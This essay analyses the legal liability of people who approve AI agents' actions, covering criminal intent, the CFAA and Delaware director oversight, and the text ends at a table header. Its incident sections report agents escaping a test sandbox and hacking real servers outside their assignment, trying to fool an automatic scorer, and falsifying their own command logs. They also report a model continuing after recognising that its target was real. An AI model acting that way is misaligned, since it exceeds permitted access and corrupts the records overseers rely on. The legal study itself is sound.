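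According to the UK Supreme Court, *Chan Wing-Siu* held that if two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed a second, the other was guilty of both if they had foreseen that possibility and carried on. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the court held that this harsher rule was wrong. Guildhall Chambers' *Ruling on Joint Enterprise* (2016) explains that foresight is evidence of intent but is not the same thing. Krook still relies on *Chan Wing-Siu* in discussing a user whose agent commits a bigger crime than the user planned, and so overstates the user's liability. If a prompt warned that the agent "may delete files", the warning would be evidence against the person who approved it, but a jury would still have to decide whether they intended the deletion.

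*Jogee* also allowed an exception for an "overwhelming supervening act", an event so far removed from what the accomplice contemplated that their earlier help no longer counts. Simester and Stark argue in *Overwhelming Supervening Acts* that this exception no longer has a place in the law, because its purpose was to soften the old foresight rule, which *Jogee* itself abolished.

A few offences make people guilty of results they could not have foreseen. Under the American felony murder rule, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack may be guilty of murder. Abbott and Sarch imagine hackers who use an AI to drain a currency fund and unforeseeably cause an electricity grid to shut down. Felony murder might cover any deaths but not damage to property, so they suggest a new offence of causing harm through criminal uses of AI. It would apply only to people who had already committed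 a crime, so it would not cover a user like the Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class.

### Refusing at the fourth checkpoint

If an approver allows three steps and refuses the fourth, the refusal matters for crimes that have not yet happened, but it does not undo an earlier approval that has already led to a crime. If the second approval let the agent break into a network, for example, that crime is complete and no later refusal can reverse it.

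The leading illustration is *The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella* (2008), in which the Supreme Court of New Hampshire upheld a high school student's conviction as an accomplice. In 2007, Formella agreed to act as a lookout while others stole mathematics exams. He and his friends checked whether anyone was around, decided that what they were doing was wrong, and left without telling the thieves.

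New Hampshire's statute, which follows the Model Penal Code, releases accomplices who end their involvement before the offence and also either deprive their earlier help of all effect, warn the police in time, or otherwise make a proper effort to prevent the crime. Formella did none of these, because he left without telling the thieves, who still thought someone was keeping watch.

What an accomplice must do to withdraw depends on the help they gave. According to the Model Penal Code's commentary, someone who supplied weapons has to get them back, while someone who only encouraged the crime may be able to cancel that encouragement by objecting in time for the others to reconsider. Approving an agent's steps is more like supplying weapons, because the agent can continue without encouragement and may still have passwords and access that the approver gave it. An approver who wants to withdraw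 should therefore revoke those permissions and stop the agent, as well as refusing the next step.

Just refusing to approve the step might be enough if it stopped the whole job. If a colleague could approve the step instead, the approver would also have to tell the people behind the scheme that they object, or warn the authorities. The approver would not have to succeed in preventing the crime.

This defence is for accomplices, so it would not help an approver who was the principal in a completed break-in. It is also less secure in federal cases, because the Congressional Research Service describes the law on withdrawing from aiding and abetting as unsettled. Withdrawing from a conspiracy requires a positive step, such as telling the authorities or the other members. It may protect a person from liability for the others' later crimes, but not for the conspiracy itself.

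Even when a refusal is no defence, it can be evidence of what the approver intended. An approver who refuses as soon as a prompt reveals the theft looks more like someone who misunderstood the first three prompts than someone who wanted the theft all along.

### Commanders and autonomous weapons

The same problem arises in international criminal law, where the stakes are higher. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, covers a person who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco doubts that this provision covers crimes committed through an AI, because an AI is not a person.

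Coco gives the example of a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters. The weapon destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a direct perpetrator if the applicable law accepts recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did for attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, which would be harder to prove.

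In a variation, a data analyst conceals the weapon's errors, an engineer overrides its safeguards, and the general authorises the strike. If they share a plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime, all three can be joint perpetrators. Each must make an essential contribution, meaning that the plan would fail without it. An approver with a real veto could meet that requirement with a single click, so proving that the approver shared the plan would be harder.

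Someone can be liable for aiding when another person commits the final crime. Coco describes an intelligence officer who oversees the development of a system for ethnic and religious profiling, which a government then uses to detain people unlawfully. The officer could be an accomplice to the officials responsible for the detentions. The Rome Statute requires that an aider act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while other international tribunals have accepted knowledge as enough.

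Command responsibility offers an analogy for people who supervise AI agents, but it doesn't directly apply to them because it requires human subordinates who commit crimes. The doctrine makes superiors criminally responsible if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Coco argues that controlling a weapon or an algorithm is different from commanding people. A superior could still be liable for failing to stop human subordinates from misusing an AI.

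### Punishing the agent itself

All of these routes depend on finding a guilty person. Abbott and Sarch use the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person is criminally at fault. In their example, an AI that buys class materials for Harvard students learns from online discussions to order radioactive material, which kills some of the students. Its designers and users had taken reasonable care.

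They argue that punishing the AI would be possible in theory. A conviction could express society's condemnation and give developers and owners a reason to prevent similar harm. The law already convicts corporations, which have no minds of their own, by attributing their employees' states of mind to them. In some cases it could similarly attribute a developer's or user's state of mind to an AI, or create offences that require no guilty mind.

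Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is not justified. It would require giving AI systems legal personality, which could encourage people to treat them as human and lead to demands for further rights. Coco reports that most scholars also reject the idea, and argues that AI lacks the awareness that guilt requires and the ability to suffer that makes punishment meaningful. Krook adds the practical objection that if a court punished one instance of a model, the user could open a new chat, while punishing the whole model would also affect instances that had done nothing wrong.

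Abbott and Sarch prefer to make a "Responsible Person" answerable for each AI. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. The Responsible Person would have a legal duty to supervise the AI and could face criminal penalties for negligently or recklessly failing to do so, but would not be guilty of the AI's act itself. If a company owned the AI and chose one of its own people for the role, Abbott and Sarch would require it to choose an executive rather than the clerk who approves the AI's steps, so that it could not set up a low-level employee as the "fall guy".

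## What the approver has to have known

A prosecutor who charges an approver with a serious crime usually has to prove what that person knew when they approved the step. The contacts example is easier to examine if the agent stops one step earlier, after finding a working password for the competitor's customer system, and asks for permission to sign in. If the approver agrees, the agent copies the list.

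The most obvious American charge is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. One of its offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The nearest English offence, in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, requires a person to cause a computer to "perform any function", which clicking "approve" plainly does. The person must also intend to get access to a program or data, and know when they click that the access is unauthorised.

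### Five states of mind at one checkpoint

| The approver's state of mind | Guilty of unauthorised access? | Other offences still possible | Evidence that would help to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the list taken | Yes | Conspiracy with a colleague; attempt, if the agent fails to get in | Instructions naming the competitor; rejection of a plan that used public sources |
| Knows the password is stolen and approves anyway | Yes | Aiding a colleague who planned the theft | A prompt stating whose password it was; enough time to read it; a worried message to a colleague |
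| Suspects, and avoids finding out | Only if this amounts to wilful blindness | Offences that need only recklessness | An earlier refusal of a similar request; an instruction to leave sources out of the summaries |
| Sees a risk and goes ahead | Probably not | Offences that need only recklessness, such as manslaughter if someone dies | A warning on the screen; training on what the warning meant |
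| Clicks without reading | No | Very few, such as negligent homicide if someone dies | A long prompt approved in two seconds |

An approver who knows that a sign-in is unauthorised is as culpable for the access as one who wants it to happen. A clerk who approves the sign-in because their job is to clear the queue, and doesn't care what happens to the competitor, still knowingly causes the unauthorised access. The difference between knowing and wanting matters more for fraud, which requires an intent to defraud, and for aiding a colleague's crime, where American courts generally expect the helper to want the crime to succeed.

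The text on the screen is the most natural evidence of what the approver knew, but a prosecutor who shows that it was displayed hasn't shown that the approver took it in. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. The time an approver took to respond can help show whether they read the text. Adults read roughly four words a second, so someone who approves a 200-word prompt in two seconds has read very little of it. That record would reflect badly on an employee at a disciplinary hearing, but it would help their defense at a criminal trial. A ten-minute pause is more ambiguous, because the approver may have been reading or may have been away from the screen.

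Earlier refusals are also ambiguous evidence of what the approver knew. An approver who refused a stolen password at the first checkpoint and accepted one at the third evidently understood what such a request meant. But someone who refused once may have assumed the agent would stop trying.

Under the Model Penal Code, people are reckless only if they are aware of the particular risk the offence concerns, here that the agent is about to enter someone else's system. People who never read prompts presumably know that agents sometimes misbehave and that one of the prompts might be dangerous, but that awareness is too general. A clerk who heard last week that this agent had tried to use a competitor's password, and still doesn't read the prompts, is much closer to being reckless.

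In *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird suggests that when a user gives vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, courts may have to consider whether a break-in was foreseeable enough to satisfy the CFAA's mental requirements. That would greatly broaden what counts as knowledge, because foreseeability is normally a test for negligence. The firm also advises companies to keep records of prompts, permissions, approvals and security alerts, which a prosecutor would ask for first.

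### Learning the truth at the third checkpoint

*Rosemond v. United States* (2014) began with a drug deal in a park. A buyer ran off with a pound of marijuana, and one of the sellers fired a gun. Prosecutors charged Justus Rosemond with using a gun in a drug crime, arguing that he had either fired it or helped whoever did. The Supreme Court held that a helper is guilty of this offence only if he knew that one of the others would be armed, and knew it early enough to do something about it, most obviously to walk away. The trial judge had not made this clear to the jury, so the Court sent the case back.

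The Court added that if someone carries on after a companion produces a gun, a jury may infer that they already knew about it. It left open how the law should treat someone who knowingly makes a crime easier but has no part or interest in it, like a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a criminal. A clerk who approves steps for a wage could argue that they fall into this category, though giving the go-ahead looks more like taking part than making a sale does.

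If there are five checkpoints and the prompt at the third reveals where the contacts come from, an approver who reads it and approves the step has guilty knowledge for that step, and for the fourth and fifth unless something reassures them in between. The first two approvals stay innocent. If the approver learns the source only from the results of the third step, the first guilty approval is the fourth.

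Strictly, *Rosemond* applies to someone who helps another person commit a crime, such as a clerk helping the sales manager. An approver who is the only human involved is subject to the more basic rule that the guilty mind and the guilty act must coincide, which has much the same effect.

Checkpoints make the *Rosemond* test easier for prosecutors to meet. A person who sees a gun halfway through a drug deal may have no safe way out, but an approver can refuse by pressing a button, usually without any danger, so it is hard to argue that the knowledge came too late to act on. Justice Alito, who dissented in part, thought intent should not depend on whether the person had a chance to leave. He argued that people who carry on because leaving is dangerous still intend to carry on, and that any excuse belongs under the defenses of duress or necessity.

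Later knowledge can't make an approver guilty for an earlier click, but it may create a duty to stop what the click started. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he had created the danger and did nothing about it once he knew. An approver who learns at the third checkpoint that the agent is still signed in to the competitor's system, and leaves it running, is in a similar position. No court has applied *Miller* to an AI agent, and it may not extend to every offence.

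### Seeing what might happen

*R v Jogee* (2016) concerned foresight of what someone else might do, rather than knowledge of an existing fact like the gun in *Rosemond*. Jogee stood at the door of a house with a bottle, urging on a friend who then stabbed a man to death inside. The judge told the jury that it could convict Jogee of murder if he had realised that his friend might use the knife intending serious harm. The UK Supreme Court set the conviction aside because such foresight is only evidence of intent. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter.

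The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Someone who joins a drug deal knowing that a companion is armed has chosen to join an armed drug deal. But when someone joins a quarrel realising that a companion might pull a knife, a jury has to decide whether they chose a stabbing.

The same distinction applies to the wording of a prompt. "The agent will sign in with a password belonging to a competitor's employee" states a fact, while "The agent may use credentials it finds" raises only a possibility. An English jury would want to know more before inferring intent from the second prompt, such as whether the job could have succeeded without the employee's password or what the agent had done on earlier runs. Under *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, a jury may find intent where a result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Having watched the agent use stolen passwords in nine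 of its last ten runs would count heavily against an approver, though nine in ten is still short of virtual certainty.

### Choosing not to look

*Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) was a civil case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a rival's fryer, using a model bought abroad that carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was wilfully blind to the infringement, and set out a test with two parts:

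- the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists;
- the defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The Court drew this test from criminal law, and criminal courts have since used it. The Court required more than recklessness, so knowing of a risk and ignoring it is not enough. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges shouldn't treat it as if it were.

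The clerk who noticed the competitor's account numbers may well satisfy the first part. The second is harder to satisfy, because the clerk only left a log unopened. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a federal appeals court found that a man who rented a house to gamblers had shown no curiosity about what they did there, but had done nothing to avoid learning the truth. The trial judge therefore should not have told the jury it could find wilful blindness. A clerk who closes the log on seeing the first suspicious line, or tells the agent to leave out its sources, gives a prosecutor a much stronger case.

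Choosing few checkpoints or short summaries will rarely meet the test by itself. When people set up an agent, they usually have no particular crime in mind, so they can't believe that one is highly probable. Prompts are also tiresome, which is an innocent reason to want fewer of them. Skipping them is already common among Claude Code users, so a jury could hardly treat it as sinister.

The timing of the choice can change this. If a manager learns on Tuesday that the agent has been signing in to a competitor's system, and on Wednesday removes the "sources" line from its summaries, the change looks much like keeping the lawyer from learning about the fryer. The history of the agent's settings would then be better evidence than any approval, and it would count against the manager who made the change, not the clerk who received the shorter summary.

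### The July 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's systems although nobody had approved a break-in. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a sealed environment without the safeguards it uses for customers. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

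In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents behaved in the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible test tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and carried on.

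If a person had reasoned like that, a prosecutor would have had most of a case. But an agent's reasoning is not the mens rea of anyone at OpenAI. The investigators worked on the agents' behaviour, and OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were outside their remit. For what the staff knew, the main evidence is therefore the company's own account:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
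|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to a hacking evaluation that was misusing an internal service; they advised that it need not stop |
| 5 and 6 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of |
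| 7 July | The hacking evaluations resumed |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |

Two of the decisions people made along the way resemble checkpoints. Staff let the run continue on 27 June, and evaluations restarted on 7 July. But they were allowing a test, and nothing suggests that anyone foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. The repairs before the restart suggest that staff thought they had dealt with the problem. OpenAI also says that the leaders handling the July response did not appreciate the significance of the agents' messages. Whether a company can "know" what its employees each knew only in part is a question about corporate criminal liability.

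OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. It also says that the company's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Under *Global-Tech*, leaving the monitors off would count as wilful blindness only if someone believed that a break-in was highly probable and left them off to avoid finding out. The published evidence suggests that leaving them off was an oversight.

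During the incident, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which the first took as authorisation. An investigator in a future case who found such an entry without its context could mistake it for a person's approval. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified some of the recorded commands in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. The falsifications they noticed were small tests, but if an agent can alter its own record, neither a prosecutor nor an approver can rely on that record alone.

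### Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents happened in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

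Someone who wanted the model to hack over the internet would not have told it that it had no internet access, so the prompt supports Anthropic's account that neither company knew of the fault. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs could have revealed the fault, which is closer to admitting negligence than to admitting anything the CFAA punishes.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real but continued, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

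A person who read Opus 4.7's reasoning at a checkpoint before approving the next step would have known that the target was real, but nobody was reading it, so nobody knew. A law that makes liability depend on knowledge therefore gives companies some reason not to look at their agents' reasoning, up to the point where not looking counts as wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an unnamed organisation during a hacking test because Irregular had not blocked the model's internet access. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who called the mistake inadvertent.

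### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA's main offences differ in what they require about access and about damage.

| Provision | What the person must do | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtain information | None required |
| (a)(4) | Knowingly access a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtain something of value | Intent to defraud |
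| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intent to cause damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness about damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None required, though there must be both damage and loss |

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that (a)(5)(B) could cover a company that disables an agent's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks. But the wording they quote counts against this, because it requires someone to have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation, even if they were only reckless about the damage. No published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. Section 3 of England's Computer Misuse Act similarly covers a person who is reckless about the damage, but only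 if they know that the act is unauthorised.

Their precedents have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers. He had misjudged how fast it would copy itself, but he had meant it to enter computers he had no right to use. In the civil case *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the carmaker had meant to send the software update that did the damage.

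The Justice Department's policy on CFAA cases is equally demanding. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that defendants were aware of the facts that made their access unauthorised. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if the accounts of the incident said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment containing a confession. He is right about the conduct, but his substitution also adds a human mind, which the real case lacks.

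Ryan Calo, a co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, also doubts that a prosecution would succeed. In the lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says that the company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than the usual definition of recklessness and closer to knowledge. His conclusion seems right under either definition, because even ordinary recklessness would not meet the CFAA's requirement of intentional access.

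Calo spoke in early August, before OpenAI published its account of the May and June warnings. Those warnings strengthen the case that someone was reckless. The legal news site Above the Law argues that OpenAI was not reckless, because it had tried to contain its models and because removing safeguards is standard practice when testing what a model can do. Neither point addresses the decision to restart two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. Negligence would still be easier to prove, because recklessness requires a particular person who saw the danger. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, knew or could have known of the warnings by the time Johnson's article appeared in October. He still said he would not look to the CFAA as it stands.

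Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over the intrusion as of 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators" (Mills, 2026). *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) finds that no existing offence squarely fits and proposes a new one for companies. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, which also permits civil claims. The nonprofit alleges that the company acted "knowingly and without permission" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", but if the case goes ahead, it could reveal more about who knew what before the restart.

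### After the first incident

Calo thinks it should be easier to prove that a company could have anticipated the next incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, goes further and argues that after several such hacks, a company whose agents carry out another has acted at least knowingly.

Anthropic's earliest incidents took place in April, three months before OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure can't show what Anthropic knew at the time. It is evidence only against companies that ran similar tests afterwards.

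Even then, knowing that something can happen is different from knowing that it will. Anthropic's break-ins occurred in about one run in 23,500, so someone who knew that figure and launched a single run would be far from certain of a crime. A company that launched another 141,006 runs without changing anything could expect about six more break-ins. The law has generally been reluctant to treat this kind of prediction across a whole programme as knowledge. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers can predict that a worker will eventually die, but nobody concludes that it knowingly killed the worker. Carrying on without new precautions would still be strong evidence of recklessness, which could be enough for offences that require no more than that.

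Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it. They present this record as a defence against a charge of recklessness, and it can be one if it shows that people took the danger seriously and had good grounds to think they had contained it. But the record would also prove that whoever signed it knew of the risk.

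## What directors and managers may delegate to an agent

Company directors have long approved a few large decisions and left the rest of the work to others. Boeing has more than 150,000 employees, but its 12 directors typically met only every month or two in the years before one of its aircraft lost a door plug in flight in 2024. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has detailed rules for directors. Prosecutors mostly have to prove what an approver knew, but Delaware's rules also cover what directors should have arranged to find out.

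### Delegating and abdicating

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can leave daily work to officers and employees. Section 141(c) lets them give most of the board's powers to a committee, which may consist of a single director. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee can't change the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or approve a step that needs a shareholder vote, such as most mergers.

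An AI agent can't sit on a board or a board committee, because section 141(b) requires every director to be human. But a board can presumably use an agent for work that it would otherwise leave to an employee.

Directors abdicate when they give up their power to decide. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a company had promised its chief executive a large payment if he left because the board was interfering unreasonably with his management. A shareholder argued that the board had abdicated, since overruling him would now be so expensive. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the directors could still overrule him and had made a business decision about what to offer him.

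By the same reasoning, a company that lets an agent run all day but can stop it has delegated the work, while a company that commits to accepting whatever the agent decides comes much closer to abdicating. The power to stop an agent does little good, though, if nobody learns in time that they should use it.

Section 141 also lets a director consent in writing to a decision that will take effect later, for example when a certain event happens. The decision must take effect within 60 days, and the director can revoke the consent until then. Someone who tells an agent to "always allow" a type of payment is also consenting in advance. An expiry date would make sense there too, because a person who gave the permission in January may not know what the agent is using it for in June.

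### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors acted loyally, in good faith and on an informed basis. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, a court will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly. Will (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, explains in the speech *Back to Basics* that directors would stop taking risks if every failure led to a lawsuit, and that judges are not experts in business.

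The protection depends on how directors reached the decision. According to *AI In The C-Suite* (2026), they must first inform themselves of all material information reasonably available. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, although the price was well above the market value of the shares.

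Those directors were much like an approver who sees a short summary and clicks "approve". But the case has a limited effect on directors' own money today, because since 1986 Delaware law has let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and many have. The exemption does not cover disloyalty or bad faith.

AI could make it harder for directors to show that they were properly informed. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, expect that directors' duties to gather enough information and use it properly will become more important. If an agent can read all of a target company's contracts overnight, lack of time becomes a weaker excuse for not checking them.

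Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that courts defer to directors on the assumption that the directors made the decision themselves. If an opaque system effectively made it, there may be no human judgment to defer to. They therefore think deference is justified only when AI informs directors' judgment without replacing it. They also warn that oversight paperwork can become a substitute for judgment.

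It is hard to tell a director who studies an agent's recommendation and agrees with it from one who approves it without reading it, since both cast the same vote. Evidence that the board had questioned or rejected earlier recommendations would help. But directors may also feel that disagreeing with an AI is risky. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects directors to compare their decisions with their company's AI predictions, and a director who overrides a prediction that proves correct could look careless.

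### A chief executive and a chatbot

A Delaware court considered a business leader's use of AI advice in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (Will, 2026). Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought a studio for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the studio's leaders in control of operations and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for specified kinds of misconduct.

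When Krafton's forecasts showed that a new game would trigger a large payment, its chief executive, Changhan Kim, looked for a way to avoid paying it. A colleague warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, and its answer was also that the payment would be difficult to cancel. It later wrote him a strategy in case negotiations failed, which included locking down the studio's access to the online stores where it published its games. Krafton followed most of the plan and dismissed the leaders.

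The court found that Krafton had breached the contract, reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the extra payment. Because the claims were contractual, the court did not decide whether taking ChatGPT's advice breached a director's duties. ChatGPT also only gave advice, and people carried out each step. Still, the court treated the plan as Krafton's own conduct and used the chats as evidence of what Kim was trying to achieve.

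### Can directors rely on an agent's report?

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reports by "any other person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the person's expertise.

An AI agent is not an officer, an employee or a legal person. An article on Mondaq concludes that directors who rely on AI must do so by relying on the people who use and validate it. That seems the safest reading of the statute, but the phrase "records of the corporation" may cover some of an agent's work. A log of the payments an agent made looks much like a ledger from ordinary accounting software, though the agent's opinion that all those payments were lawful is harder to describe as a record.

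Even a report from a person doesn't protect directors who accept it blindly. In *Van Gorkom*, the directors could not rely on the chief executive's presentation, partly because he knew too little about the agreement. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, applies the same principle to AI in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A board that adopts an AI system to monitor critical risks and never reconsiders whether to trust it may get little protection from its formal reliance on the system.

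Requiring an employee to validate the agent's report may improve the directors' legal position without making the report more accurate. If the employee signs it without checking, the directors may still be protected because they reasonably trusted the employee, who then takes the blame. The employee could not rely on section 141(e), because it covers only directors.

### The duty to find out

The leading case on oversight is *Caremark* (1996), which arose after a healthcare company paid about $250 million over allegedly illegal payments to doctors. In approving a settlement, the Court of Chancery explained that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting such problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable in two situations:

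- they completely failed to set up a reporting system or controls;
- they set one up but consciously failed to monitor it, or ignored its warnings.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no procedure that required managers to report problems. Managers did talk to the board about general operations, but the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead because food safety was central to the business and these reports were not enough.

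In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers have a duty of oversight too, usually limited to their own area of work. Officers also have to pass serious warnings upwards. The defendant was the company's head of human resources, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The duty of oversight would not apply to an ordinary clerk who approves an agent's steps, but it could apply to the senior officer responsible for the department that uses the agent.

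### From boardrooms to checkpoints

These cases suggest three tests for a system of checkpoints. One is whether the important facts reach the approver. In the stolen customer list example, a prompt that gives the number of contacts but not their source resembles the general reports at Blue Bell. The approver needs to know whose systems the agent entered and whose passwords it used. A company that sends an agent to collect data can foresee these questions, just as an ice-cream maker can foresee questions about listeria.

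The choice of threshold also matters. Suppose an agent needs approval for any payment over $10,000 and makes 40 payments of $9,900 to the same supplier. It has spent $396,000 without needing approval, and the approver received no warning. Whoever set the threshold should have considered whether the agent could split payments, and whoever supervises the agent should look at the total.

Matera makes a similar point about AI systems that select which risks are reported to a board. Directors can't consciously ignore a warning they never received, but they may see signs that the monitoring is failing, such as a sharp drop in alerts or a regulator finding a problem the system missed. If they keep relying on the system without checking it, a court might infer bad faith. Companies should therefore give the approver some information that does not come from the agent.

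An alarm has to reach someone who can act on it. When one of the studio's leaders in the Krafton case downloaded large amounts of company data, an automatic alert reached an operations manager. She asked him about it, and he replied that he was "just backing a few things up". The court held that her knowledge of the download did not by itself mean that Krafton knew. A company that sends an agent's alarms to a junior employee may leave its leaders uninformed. Companies should decide beforehand who investigates an alarm, who can stop the agent, and whether the agent may continue in the meantime.

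JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have made a specific committee responsible for overseeing AI. That figure doesn't show what reaches those committees or how they respond.

### How much a board can get wrong

It is very hard to hold someone personally liable for a failure of oversight. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that the *Caremark* court called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Delaware courts had been growing more receptive to these claims for some years, and an earlier one over two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX settled for $237.5 million. But in August 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a new claim about a door plug in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026).

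The shareholders listed 95 pages of warnings that they said the board had ignored. Most came from routine reports about problems such as inexperienced workers, faulty parts and debris left in aircraft. Zurn found that these showed that the board was receiving extensive information about safety, and agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". To count as a red flag, a warning has to point to a violation of the law or a serious disaster, be visible to the directors, and concern a problem similar to the one that later caused the harm. Directors who ignore such a warning are not liable unless they acted in bad faith, even if they were grossly negligent.

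One problem was that employees wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Managers told the board that the problem had remained steady from 2021 to 2023 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. Zurn did not treat this as a red flag, because managers were investigating the causes and trying new remedies. A board can therefore escape liability even when its company's remedies aren't working.

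The decision makes sense when someone receives hundreds of vague warnings, and it fits the evidence on approval fatigue. A log of 500 alerts is weak proof that an approver deliberately ignored the one that mattered. But a company could use the same reasoning to benefit from burying a serious alert among trivial ones. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, recommend clear channels for escalating problems and records of how the company followed them up. They represented Boeing in the case, but their advice would also help approvers, because following it would separate urgent warnings from routine ones.

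### Human managers and AI agents

The rules for directors developed around human managers, who have their own reasons to behave well. Many of those reasons are missing or weaker for an AI agent.

| Safeguard | Human manager | AI agent |
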